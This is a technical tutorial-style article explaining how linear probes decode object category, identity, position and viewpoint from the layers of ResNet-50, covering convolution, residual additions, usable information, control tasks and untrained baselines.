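# Decoding object category, identity, position and viewpoint from the layers of residual convolutional networks

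## Residual networks and the object properties to be decoded

A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network for images in which each group of layers adds a correction to its own input and passes on the sum. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the design and trained it to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million labelled training images. This training scores the network only on the name it gives the object. To get from the pixels to the name, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Given the activations from halfway through the network for a picture of a car, can a researcher tell that the object is a car, which car it is, where it lies in the frame and which way it faces?

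A network trained to recognize a car in any position might do best to discard position early. But it might equally need to work out position and orientation to recognize the car, which could make them easier to decode in deeper layers. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights are fitted to predict one property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes probing as a way to ask whether a given part of a model holds any information about a given factor. Applying this to a ResNet requires identifying its parts and defining the factors exactly.

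### Convolution, stride, padding and pooling

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is an array of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, with three channels (red, green and blue) at each location. A convolutional layer turns one such array into another using filters. A filter is a small block of weights, say three locations high and three wide, with a weight for each input channel at every location. The layer places the filter over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the corresponding number, and writes the sum of the products at the matching location of the output. It repeats this across the grid with the same weights. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives a large sum where the picture is dark on the left and bright on the right, and zero on a plain surface. Each filter produces one output channel, so a layer with 64 filters produces a grid with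 64 numbers at every location. The whole output is called a feature map.

Stride is the number of locations by which the filter moves between one sum and the next. At stride 2 the output grid has half the height and half the width of the input. Padding deals with the border, where a filter centred on an edge location would hang over the side. The layer surrounds its input with extra locations, and ResNets fill these with zeros, hence "zero padding". For an input n locations wide, a filter k wide, padding p on each side and stride s, the output width is

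(n + 2p − k) / s + 1, rounded down.

With k = 3, p = 1 and s = 1 the grid keeps its size.

Since the weights are the same everywhere, shifting the object shifts the pattern of activations. If one grid step corresponds to 4 pixels, moving a car 32 pixels to the right moves its pattern 8 steps to the right. This property of the feature map is called translation equivariance. It is exact only for shifts that are whole multiples of the grid step, and only away from the border, where padded zeros enter the sums and may provide a cue to absolute position. Convolution has no comparable rule for rotating an object in depth. The front and side views of a car show different surfaces, and no shift of the grid converts one pattern into the other.

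Between convolutions, a ResNet applies batch normalization, which rescales and shifts each channel, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum. Near the end of the network, global average pooling replaces each channel's grid with its mean. If a channel has high values wherever there is a wheel, its mean is about the same whether the wheel is on the left or the right.

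### One image through ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is named for the fifty layers with trained weights along its main path: one initial convolution, three convolutions in each of sixteen residual blocks, and the final layer that computes the class scores. The blocks fall into four stages. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, a standard implementation, calls them layer1 to layer4. The grids and channel counts below come from He and colleagues. The last column gives the width of the patch of the original picture that can affect a single location, ignoring the picture's edges. It is calculated from the filter sizes and strides in PyTorch's version.

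| Output of | Blocks | Grid | Channels | Numbers in all | Patch width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | – | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 | 1 |
| First convolution | – | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 | 7 |
| Max pooling | – | 56 × 56 | 64 | 200,704 | 11 |
| layer1 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 35 |
| layer2 | 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 91 |
| layer3 | 6 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 | 267 |
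| layer4 | 3 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 | 427 |
| Global average pooling | – | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | whole image |
| Class scores | – | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

The first convolution uses 64 filters of 7 by 7 with stride 2 and padding 3, so the formula above gives an output width of (224 + 6 − 7)/2 + 1, or 112 after rounding down. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 patch, again at stride 2, reducing the grid to 56 by 56. Each block after that is a bottleneck of three convolutions. In layer1, a 1 by 1 convolution reduces the number of channels to 64, a 3 by 3 convolution works on the reduced map, and another 1 by 1 convolution raises the number to 256. Only the 3 by 3 convolution mixes neighbouring locations. The first block in each of layer2, layer3 and layer4 halves the grid's height and width.

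The output of layer1 has more than five times as many numbers as the input image. Each later stage quarters the number of locations and doubles the number of channels, which halves the total, so the output of layer4 still has two thirds as many numbers as the input. Global average pooling then makes a much larger cut, reducing the 49 numbers in each channel to one. These counts don't determine what the layers encode, but lack of room is a poor reason to expect position or viewpoint information to disappear before pooling.

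Each class score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 pooled numbers plus a constant, and softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The network's last layer is therefore a linear readout of category. Training directly shapes the pooled vector so that a weighted sum can recover the class, but not so that one can recover position or viewpoint.

"ResNet-50" is the name of more than one network, which matters when results from different studies disagree. PyTorch supplies two sets of trained weights for the same 25.6 million parameters. One reproduces the simple original training and names 76.1% of ImageNet test images correctly; the other comes from a newer recipe and reaches 80.9%. There is also a difference in wiring. In the original, the 1 by 1 convolution that opens the first block of layer2, layer3 and layer4 has stride 2, and so has the shortcut around it, so both routes read one location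 in four and skip the rest. PyTorch moves the stride to the 3 by 3 convolution, whose overlapping patches cover every location. The sizes in the table are the same either way, but the fate of fine detail about position need not be. (The corresponding table in Alain and Bengio prints 28 by 28 for the first stage, where the architecture gives 56 by 56.)

### The residual addition

Write x for the input of a block and r(x) for what its three convolutions compute from x. The block adds the two arrays number by number and then applies the ReLU:

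output = ReLU(x + r(x)).

He and colleagues adopted this form because very deep networks without it trained badly. A plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than a plain 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. Its error was also higher on the training images, so overfitting could not explain the difference. With the additions, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%. They reasoned that if a block has little to contribute, training can push r(x) towards zero, whereas a plain stack of layers would have to learn to copy its input through several nonlinear steps.

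For decoding, the interest of the addition lies in what it does to information already present. Suppose for a moment that there were no ReLU after the sum. Three blocks in a row would then give

x₃ = x₀ + r₁(x₀) + r₂(x₁) + r₃(x₂),

so that the later activations contain the earlier ones as a term. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this for any number of blocks. A weighted sum taken over x₃ is therefore the same weighted sum taken over x₀, plus three contributions from the corrections. If some set of weights recovers the car's position from x₀, it will still recover it from x₃ unless the corrections interfere with that particular sum. They may well interfere. But a block has to do something to remove a property, and a block that does nothing preserves it.

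In the standard ResNet-50 the equation holds only approximately, for two reasons. First, a ReLU follows the addition. The input to a block comes from an earlier ReLU and has no negative entries, so the later ReLU changes an entry only where a negative correction is larger in magnitude than the input value. A value of 0.8 with a correction of −0.3 becomes 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. With a correction of −1.1 it becomes −0.3, which the ReLU sets to zero, and 0.8 can no longer be told apart from 0.7 at that entry. Second, x and r(x) must have the same size. Where a stage changes the number of channels, the network applies a trained 1 by 1 convolution to x before the addition. In PyTorch's ResNet-50 this happens in the first block of every stage, four blocks out of sixteen. The argument for persistence is therefore fairly good within a stage and weaker from one stage to the next. Kaiming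 He and colleagues also tested a block with the ReLU moved inside r, which makes the sum exact within a stage, but PyTorch's ResNet-50 keeps the original order.

### Category, identity, position and viewpoint

The factors are easiest to define on a small set of rendered images. Suppose we have three-dimensional computer models of three cars, three chairs, three aeroplanes and three shoes. We render each of these twelve objects from eight directions, turning it about its vertical axis in steps of 45 degrees, and paste each rendering at nine positions in a 224 by 224 pixel frame, centred 48, 112 or 176 pixels from the left and the same from the top. Lighting and size stay fixed. This gives 12 × 8 × 9 = 864 images, each labelled with its object's category, identity, position and viewpoint.

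- **Category** is the kind of object, such as car. A guess is right one time in four.
- **Identity** is the individual object, such as the second of the three cars. A guess among all twelve is right one time in twelve, but a guess by someone who already knows the category is right one time in three.
- **Position** is the place of the object in the frame, such as top left. A guess is right one time in nine.
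- **Viewpoint** is the orientation of the object relative to the camera, such as 90 degrees from the front. A guess is right one time in eight.

The literature makes the same distinctions with small differences. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, treat category and identity as coarse and precise labels on one scale, and count changes in position, size and pose among those that preserve identity. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, use 548 object models in 117 categories and treat identity as the particular model shown in the image. Their position and orientation labels are continuous: horizontal and vertical coordinates, distance from the camera, and three angles of rotation.

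Neighbouring object positions in the invented set are 64 pixels apart, which is 16 steps on the network's grid in layer1, 8 in layer2, 4 in layer3 and 2 in layer4. Global average pooling removes the grid, so the distance can no longer be measured in grid steps.

Viewpoint is harder to define than category, identity or position. Xie and colleagues measure rotation from an orientation fixed in advance for each object model. A car has an obvious front, but whether a chair and a shoe face the same way is partly a matter of convention, so reading off the angle may first require knowing what the object is. Symmetry is a further difficulty. A plain rectangular table looks the same after half a turn, and no decoder can distinguish two viewpoints that produce identical images.

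### Why the properties must vary independently

In the invented set, every category appears equally often at every position and from every viewpoint. For instance, each pairing of a category with a position has 24 images. This balance is the main reason for building a set instead of collecting photographs.

If the designer had carelessly placed 90% of the cars in the left column and 90% of the other objects elsewhere, a probe trained to detect whether an object is in the left column could score 90% from activations that encoded category but not position. It would then be wrong to conclude from the score that the activations encoded position. Backgrounds raise the same problem. Photographs of aeroplanes tend to contain sky, so a probe that identifies aeroplanes in them may be relying on the sky's blue colour.

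Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) avoided this in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. For each image they chose one of seven categories, one of seven objects within it, a random background photograph that they used only once, and a random position, size and orientation. With 40 images per object, this produced 1,960 images whose backgrounds gave no information about the object. The invented set can do the same by placing each of its 864 renderings on a different, randomly chosen photograph. The resulting images are less realistic, since they include chairs floating over scenery, and few images like that appear among the ordinary photographs used to train a network.

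Wide variation also makes the test hard enough to be informative. DiCarlo and colleagues observe that if an object always produced the same image, one could identify it from the raw response of the retina. Cadieu and colleagues found that simple models of early visual processing, which do well when objects vary little, performed near chance at categorizing the objects in their varied image set. A probe's category score therefore means little without knowing how much the objects varied in position and orientation.

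### The ventral stream

Much of the evidence on these questions, and several of the hypotheses, come from neuroscience. The ventral stream is the chain of areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition, running from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). It broadly resembles a convolutional network. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V1 neurons respond to local edges of a particular orientation, V4 neurons to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons to more complex shapes over larger regions. DiCarlo and colleagues call this process "untangling". All the views of one object form a surface in the space of possible neural responses. The surfaces of different objects are tangled together in early areas, but by IT they are flat enough for a weighted sum with a threshold to separate them. The later areas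 make existing information accessible to a simple readout without adding any.

Accounts of the ventral stream differ on position and viewpoint. An older account assigns "what" to the ventral stream and "where" to the dorsal stream, and Cadieu and colleagues accordingly list position, size and pose as nuisances that IT tolerates. Xie and colleagues cite recordings in which the ventral stream encodes position and pose along with identity. The two descriptions are compatible because one weighted sum over a population of neurons, or over a layer of a ResNet, can detect cars regardless of position, while another weighted sum over the same units can be used to estimate their position.

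## What a linear probe measures

To find such weighted sums in a ResNet, a researcher runs labelled images through the network, records the activations at one layer and fits weights that predict the label from them. Interpreting the prediction score takes care, because the architecture, the probe or the choice of images can contribute as much to a high score as anything the network learned.

### Fitting a probe

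Write h for the activations at one layer, laid out as a list of d numbers. For a property with D classes, Alain and Bengio use the probe

p = softmax(Wh + b).

For a probe that computes D scores from d inputs, W holds D × d weights and b holds D constants. The network's last layer has the same form. Softmax exponentiates the D scores and divides each result by their sum. A probe that predicts the four categories of the invented image set from the 2,048 pooled activations of ResNet-50 has 4 × 2,048 + 4 = 8,196 trained parameters.

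Fitting means choosing W and b to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct category) over the training images. If the probe always gives the correct category a probability of 1, the cross-entropy is zero. If it always gives each of the four categories a probability of 1/4, the cross-entropy is log 4, or 2 bits with logarithms to base 2. The cross-entropy is convex in W and b, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

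Continuous properties, such as the horizontal coordinate of a car, call for regression. Ridge regression is the usual choice. Subtract the training average from every activation and from the property, put the activations of n images into a matrix H with n rows and d columns, and put the n property values into a list y. The weights w should minimize

‖y − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, whose strength λ the researcher sets. Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form:

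w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when there are more activations than images. Any positive λ cures that. Angles need one extra step, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart as numbers but almost the same orientation. The common remedy is to predict the sine and cosine of the angle.

The score for a regression is usually R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared deviation from the mean. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the mean. R² can fall below zero on new images.

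The network's weights stay frozen while the probe is fitted. Alain and Bengio block the training signal from passing back into the network, since otherwise the probe would alter what it is meant to measure. Freezing also saves time, because the network has to process each image only once. They could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, but could read stored activations from disk at about 6,000 per second. The images are split into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choosing settings such as λ, and a test set, held out until the end, for computing the score.

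### Information that is present and information that is decodable

A layer can contain a property that no linear probe can read from it. The standard measure of what a layer contains is mutual information, written I(s; h). It is the number of bits by which knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about the property s, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Each block of a ResNet computes its output from the previous block's output alone, so the property, the image x and the successive activations form a chain, s → x → h₁ → h₂ and so on. The data processing inequality applies to any such chain:

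I(s; x) ≥ I(s; h₁) ≥ I(s; h₂) ≥ …

The error of a category probe falls almost steadily from the first block of ResNet-50 to the last, even though no layer can contain more information about the category than the pixels do.

These facts are compatible because mutual information places no limit on the decoder, while a linear probe is a very limited one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. They define usable information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

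I_V(h → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s | h).

Here H_V(s | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach from the activations, and H_V(s) is the lowest it can reach without them. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only softmax probes of the form above, the result is how much the best probe lowers cross-entropy compared with guessing without the activations. With four equally common categories, guessing gives a cross-entropy of 2 bits, so if the best probe reaches 0.5 bits, the activations contain 1.5 bits of linearly usable information. For linear regression with errors of a fixed size, the result is R² times the variance of the property.

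Usable information can rise with depth. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no information and only makes existing information more usable, so the data processing inequality still holds. This wording is more careful than that of Xu and colleagues, who describe the rise as a violation of the inequality. The distinction between existing and usable information also matters for interpreting negative results. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) point out that by "not encoded" they mean not linearly encoded, so a visual concept may still be present in another form.

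### A worked example on four pixels

In a toy example, four pixels form a ring. Object A lights two adjacent pixels and object B lights two opposite ones. Each object appears in all four shifts, but B looks the same after a shift of two pixels, so it produces only two distinct images.

| Object and shift | Pixels | ReLU map | Mean of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0.25 |
| A at 2 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0.25 |
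| A at 3 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.25 |
| A at 4 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 0.25 |
| B at 1 or 3 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| B at 2 or 4 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

No linear probe on the pixels can tell A from B. With two classes, the probe reduces to a single score, w·x + b, which should be positive for every image of A and negative for every image of B. The average score over the four shifts of A equals the score of A's average image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so that score would have to be positive. But B has the same average image, so the same score would also have to be negative, which is impossible whatever the weights. Grosse's *Lecture 1, Part 2* gives this argument for patterns of 16 pixels.

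The argument rules out only perfect separation. Weights of (1, 0, 1, 0) give every image of A a score of 1 and the images of B scores of 2 and 0, so the rule "above 1.5 means B" gets six of the eight cases right. Fitting by cross-entropy would not find this rule. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the cross-entropy depends on the difference between the average images of A and B. That difference is zero, and in a convex problem a point with zero slope is a minimum. The fitted probe therefore gives every image even odds, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits even though the best linear rule scores 75%.

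Now let one convolutional filter and a ReLU process the ring, computing at each location

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ − 1).

The result is 1 where two neighbouring pixels are both lit and 0 everywhere else. Object A produces a single 1 at its own location, and B produces only zeros. A linear probe can now read category by summing the map and classifying the object as A if the total exceeds 0.5. It can also read A's position, since y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃ + 4y₄ equals the location number. No weighted sum of the pixels equals that number at all four locations. The images of A at locations 1 and 3 add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do those at 2 and 4, so any weighted sum must give both pairs the same total, but the location numbers add up to 4 for the first pair and 6 for the second. A four-way softmax probe could still read A's location from the pixels by giving location i the score xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁. Whether a property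 is linearly decodable can therefore depend on how the researcher encodes the label, in this case as a number or as one of four classes.

Global average pooling averages the map, giving 0.25 for A and 0 for B. Category can still be decoded from this mean, but no decoder can recover position. Information has decreased at each step, from six distinct images to five distinct maps (B's two images produce the same map) to two distinct means.

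Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021) proved a general version in *Capacity of Group-Invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*. Suppose that shifting an object only shifts its feature map, with wrap-around at the edges. Then a linear probe on the full map can separate two sets of objects in all their shifts only if a linear probe on the channel means can. A probe that sorts objects regardless of position could therefore separate no more with the 100,352 numbers in the output of layer4 than with the 2,048 means. Padding and stride make this approximate in a real ResNet, but the theorem still explains why pooling can reduce a category probe's accuracy so little while removing the spatial layout that a position probe would use.

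The four-pixel map gained decodability while losing information, but decodability can improve without that loss. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built a residual network in which every layer before the final averaging has an exact inverse. They could reconstruct ImageNet pictures from its last feature map with a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The network still classified 73.3% of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 75.3% for a ResNet-50, and a linear classifier trained on 100 of the classes improved with depth in both networks. However, the deeper classifiers in the invertible network also had more inputs, because they read the mean of each channel and the network quadruples its channels whenever it halves the grid's height and width.

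An ordinary ResNet-50 loses detail inside its blocks. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, used linear decoders to reconstruct each convolution's input from its output. For convolutions with filters larger than 1 by 1, R² was close to 1 at the start of the network and 0.1 to 0.4 at the end, both in ResNet-50 and in six other networks. But these convolutions lie inside r(x), and the shortcut carries x around them, so the output of a whole block may preserve much more.

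### Chance, penalty and sample size

In the invented set, an accuracy of 30% is barely above chance for category (25%) but well above it for identity (8.3%). Chance may also be too low a baseline. For example, a probe that could decode only the category would still score 33% on identity.

The penalty λ makes a probe's R² depend on the scale of the activations. Suppose one activation equals a car's horizontal coordinate multiplied by a constant a, with no noise, and the squared coordinates add up to 100 over the training images. With λ = 1, ridge regression predicts the true coordinate multiplied by 100a² / (100a² + 1). For a = 1 the factor is 0.99 and R² is almost exactly 1. For a = 0.1 the factor is 0.5 and R² drops to 0.75, although the activation still determines the coordinate exactly. A fixed penalty can therefore make a property seem to fade from one layer to the next when only its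 scale has changed. Rescaling each activation to the same variance reduces this problem, as does choosing λ separately for each layer.

The number of images matters in relation to the number of activations. For P points in N dimensions with no special alignments among them, the fraction of all two-way labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce perfectly is

f(P, N) = 2^(1−P) × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

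where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Farrell and colleagues take this count from a 1965 theorem by Cover. The fraction is 1 whenever P is no larger than N, and still one half when P is twice N. The invented set has 864 images and the pooled output of ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels on the training images, including labels from a coin toss. Training accuracy is worthless here. Only held-out images count, and large layers usually need some reduction in the number of features first.

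### New images, new objects, new positions

Held-out images can differ from the training images in more than one way, and each way tests a different kind of generalization. The invented set allows at least these splits:

| Held out | Training images | Test images | The weights must work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 778 | 86 | new combinations of familiar objects, positions and viewpoints |
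| One object per category | 576 | 288 | unfamiliar cars, chairs, aeroplanes and shoes |
| The centre position | 768 | 96 | a new place in the frame |
| The 90-degree viewpoint | 756 | 108 | a new orientation |

A category probe could do well on the random tenth by identifying each of the twelve objects and mapping it to its category label. It would then probably fail on a fourth car. Some combinations of probe and held-out data make no sense, because an identity probe cannot output an object that was absent from its training, and a nine-way position classifier cannot output a position that was never a training label. A regression can predict the centre position without training on it, since the centre lies between the training positions.

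*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trains probes to predict an object's typical colour from a greyscale picture, and tests them on object classes that were absent from probe training. If the same classes appeared in both sets, a probe could recognize bananas and repeat the label "yellow". For probes that predict the object class itself, the study puts different images of the same classes in the training and test sets, because a probe has to be trained on a class before it can predict it.

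A demanding split can also understate what a layer contains. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes trained on natural photographs to separate figures from their background transferred poorly to artificial images whose only cue was convexity, symmetry or parallelism. Probes trained directly on such images did much better, so the activations contained the cues, but along different directions from those that worked for photographs. Similarly, a viewpoint probe trained on cars could fail on chairs even though the orientation of each can be decoded separately.

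### Untrained networks as a baseline

Good performance on new objects still does not show that training the network produced the decodable property. The natural comparison is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Alain and Bengio tested a small, untrained convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A probe on the input misclassified about 8% of the test digits. A probe on the network's random features misclassified about 2%, and most of the improvement came from the first ReLU.

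Random filters help for the same reason that the ReLU map helped with four pixels. Many different random sums, with negative values set to zero, form a varied set of nonlinear features, and some weighted sum of these is likely to approximate the property being decoded. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that with enough random features a linear probe can decode almost any smooth property to any desired accuracy. In their simulation, about 100 random features were enough to recover two hidden coordinates with R² close to 1. They then predicted the features from the coordinates. With 1,024 features, the coordinates explained about 20% of the features' variance in the random network and 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe scored almost perfectly on both networks, so a property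 can be decoded almost perfectly even when it accounts for little of a layer's variance.

The most relevant baseline study for ResNets is Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They drew images of every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, placing each shape at a random position and rotating it by up to 45 degrees. They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to classify one of the three properties while the other two varied independently. Each training set had 3,430 images and seven classes per property, and the validation images always included values of the non-target properties that were missing from training, such as an unfamiliar shape in a familiar colour. They then fitted linear probes for all three properties to the upper layers. They also used a second set of images, in which small copies of one letter formed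 a large letter.

Before any training, colour, shape and texture could all be decoded above the chance level of 14.3%. Probes on the untrained ResNet-50 decoded colour perfectly, and shape more accurately than texture. On the letter images, where chance was 4.3%, probes on the same network identified the large letter and the small one with about 25% accuracy before global average pooling and slightly less after it.

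Training raised accuracy for the property the network had to name, unless it was already perfect. It lowered accuracy for the other properties, which stayed above chance. Training had therefore partly removed these other properties, but without the untrained baseline, a reader might take the above-chance scores as a sign that the network had learned them.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a property stays decodable when it is useful for the task. When shape and colour always went together, so that either was enough to give the answer, the trained ResNet-50 favoured colour, and shape became less decodable than in the untrained network. When the task was to name the shape and colour predicted it only some of the time, colour generally became less decodable or stayed level until it predicted shape about 90% of the time. These results suggest that viewpoint might not become easier to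 decode even if it helps a network recognize objects, because the network may favour an easier property. However, the networks were trained on a few thousand flat, synthetic images rather than on ImageNet, and although position and rotation varied, Hermann and Lampinen did not decode them.

A probe that scores well on an untrained network can also reveal a shortcut in the data. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) used linear probes to predict distance from the camera in indoor photographs. The average error was 0.875 metres with a trained vision transformer and about 1.07 metres with a random one. The study attributes the random network's performance to its built-in position signals, which help because the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer things than the top. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found a smaller gap for a network that handles molecules. The probe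 for drug-likeness scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one, so the high scores reflected the architecture and the input format.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) keeps the network's activations and replaces the labels with random ones, whereas a comparison with an untrained network keeps the task and changes the activations. The paper's probes predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that produces a list of activations for each word in a sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A multilayer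 perceptron (MLP) probe has at least one layer of nonlinear units between the activations and the answer.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracies on the real tags are nearly identical, but the large MLP could memorize arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned the real ones. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. Smaller probes, fewer training examples and suitable weight penalties improved selectivity for part of speech, but dropout, the most popular precaution at the time, did not reliably improve it.

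Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe guess its part of speech. An untrained version of the network came close to the second layer's accuracy, at 96.3%, but with a selectivity of only 20.6. Similar scores from a trained and an untrained network may therefore arise in different ways.

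The same test also works on the invented images. One can divide the twelve objects at random into four groups of three, so that one group might contain two chairs and a shoe, and train a probe to predict the group. If it does as well as the category probe on new images of the same objects, the category score may come from recognizing individual objects. For viewpoint, one can shuffle the eight angle labels separately for each object. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels scores as well as one trained on the true labels, it has learned each object's views separately, and there is no evidence that the objects share an orientation code.

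The design of control tasks is open to dispute. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal control probe only memorizes and the two tasks differ in kind. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which accounts for the probe's complexity and avoids tuning for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, with more attention to what a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies language models whose success depends on how far along a chain of reasoning an activation is taken. One of its controls gives all activations at the same point in the chain a single random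 label, and another shuffles the real labels among them.

### Nonlinear probes

An MLP probe on the four raw pixels could separate A from B perfectly by computing ReLU(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ − 1) itself. This would confirm that the pixels contain the category information, but it would not show whether the network had made the category easy to decode. As the family of permitted probes grows, usable information approaches mutual information, and by the data processing inequality no layer could then have more usable information about the category than the input image.

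When a linear probe fails to read a property, a nonlinear probe can help show whether the property is missing or present in another form. Hermann and Lampinen used one this way on small networks trained to label strings of 32 binary digits. The label depended partly on an easy feature, readable by a weighted sum, and partly on a difficult one, which required comparing two digits. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When they made the easy feature agree with the label more often, the networks came to depend on it, and linear probes could no longer read the difficult feature well. A nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better, which suggests that the networks had largely stopped computing the difficult feature.

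A nonlinear probe's poor score is limited evidence about what a layer encodes. *From Edges to Depth* reports that an MLP with 197,000 parameters predicted distance less accurately than a linear probe with 769, and takes this as a sign that distance lies in a clean linear subspace. But an MLP that overfits a limited set of images would do worse even if distance were not encoded that way. Spiridonov and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds because, where a layer compressed its input, larger decoders kept recovering more of it. Their comparisons between trained and random weights were more stable than the scores. In 18 of 20 pairings of a layer with a network, switching from the linear decoder to the largest nonlinear one did not change which weights preserved more.

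## Category and individual identity

Researchers have studied category more closely than any other property across the layers of ResNets. ImageNet supplies the category labels. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, so a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how well a classifier of the same kind can already separate the categories there.

### Category in the sixteen blocks of ResNet-50

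Alain and Bengio fitted a separate 1,000-way probe at each of the sixteen residual blocks of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They wanted to learn whether successive blocks refine one representation or whether the representation changes more fundamentally where the spatial grid shrinks and the number of channels increases.

A probe on the full output of a layer1 block would need about 803 million weights, roughly thirty times as many as the whole network. Each probe therefore received only the average of each channel over its grid, as in global average pooling. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that each probe misclassified.

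| Stage | Inputs to each probe | Error after each block, in order |
|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| layer2 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| layer3 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| layer4 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

Guessing would give an error of 0.999, and a probe on the input image had an error of 0.99. (The non-standard grid size that Alain and Bengio print for layer1 makes no difference here, because the averaging removes the grid.)

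The error falls within every stage, and it falls most across the six blocks of layer3, from 0.77 to 0.51. All probes within a stage have the same number of inputs, so probe size can't explain these gains. The number of inputs doubles between stages, which could lower the error even if the new block did nothing useful. But the error drops by only 0.01 on entering layer2 and rises by 0.01 on entering layer3, so extra inputs evidently don't help much by themselves. The error drops from 0.51 to 0.41 on entering layer4, where the first block both computes new features and doubles their number. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

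Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The last probe takes nearly the same input as the network's own final layer, yet its error is 0.31, while PyTorch's ResNet-50, trained the original way, has an error of about 0.24. Part of the gap may come from how the probe was fitted or from the different set of weights. The probed layers are named add_1 to add_16, which suggests that the probes use each block's sum before the final ReLU.

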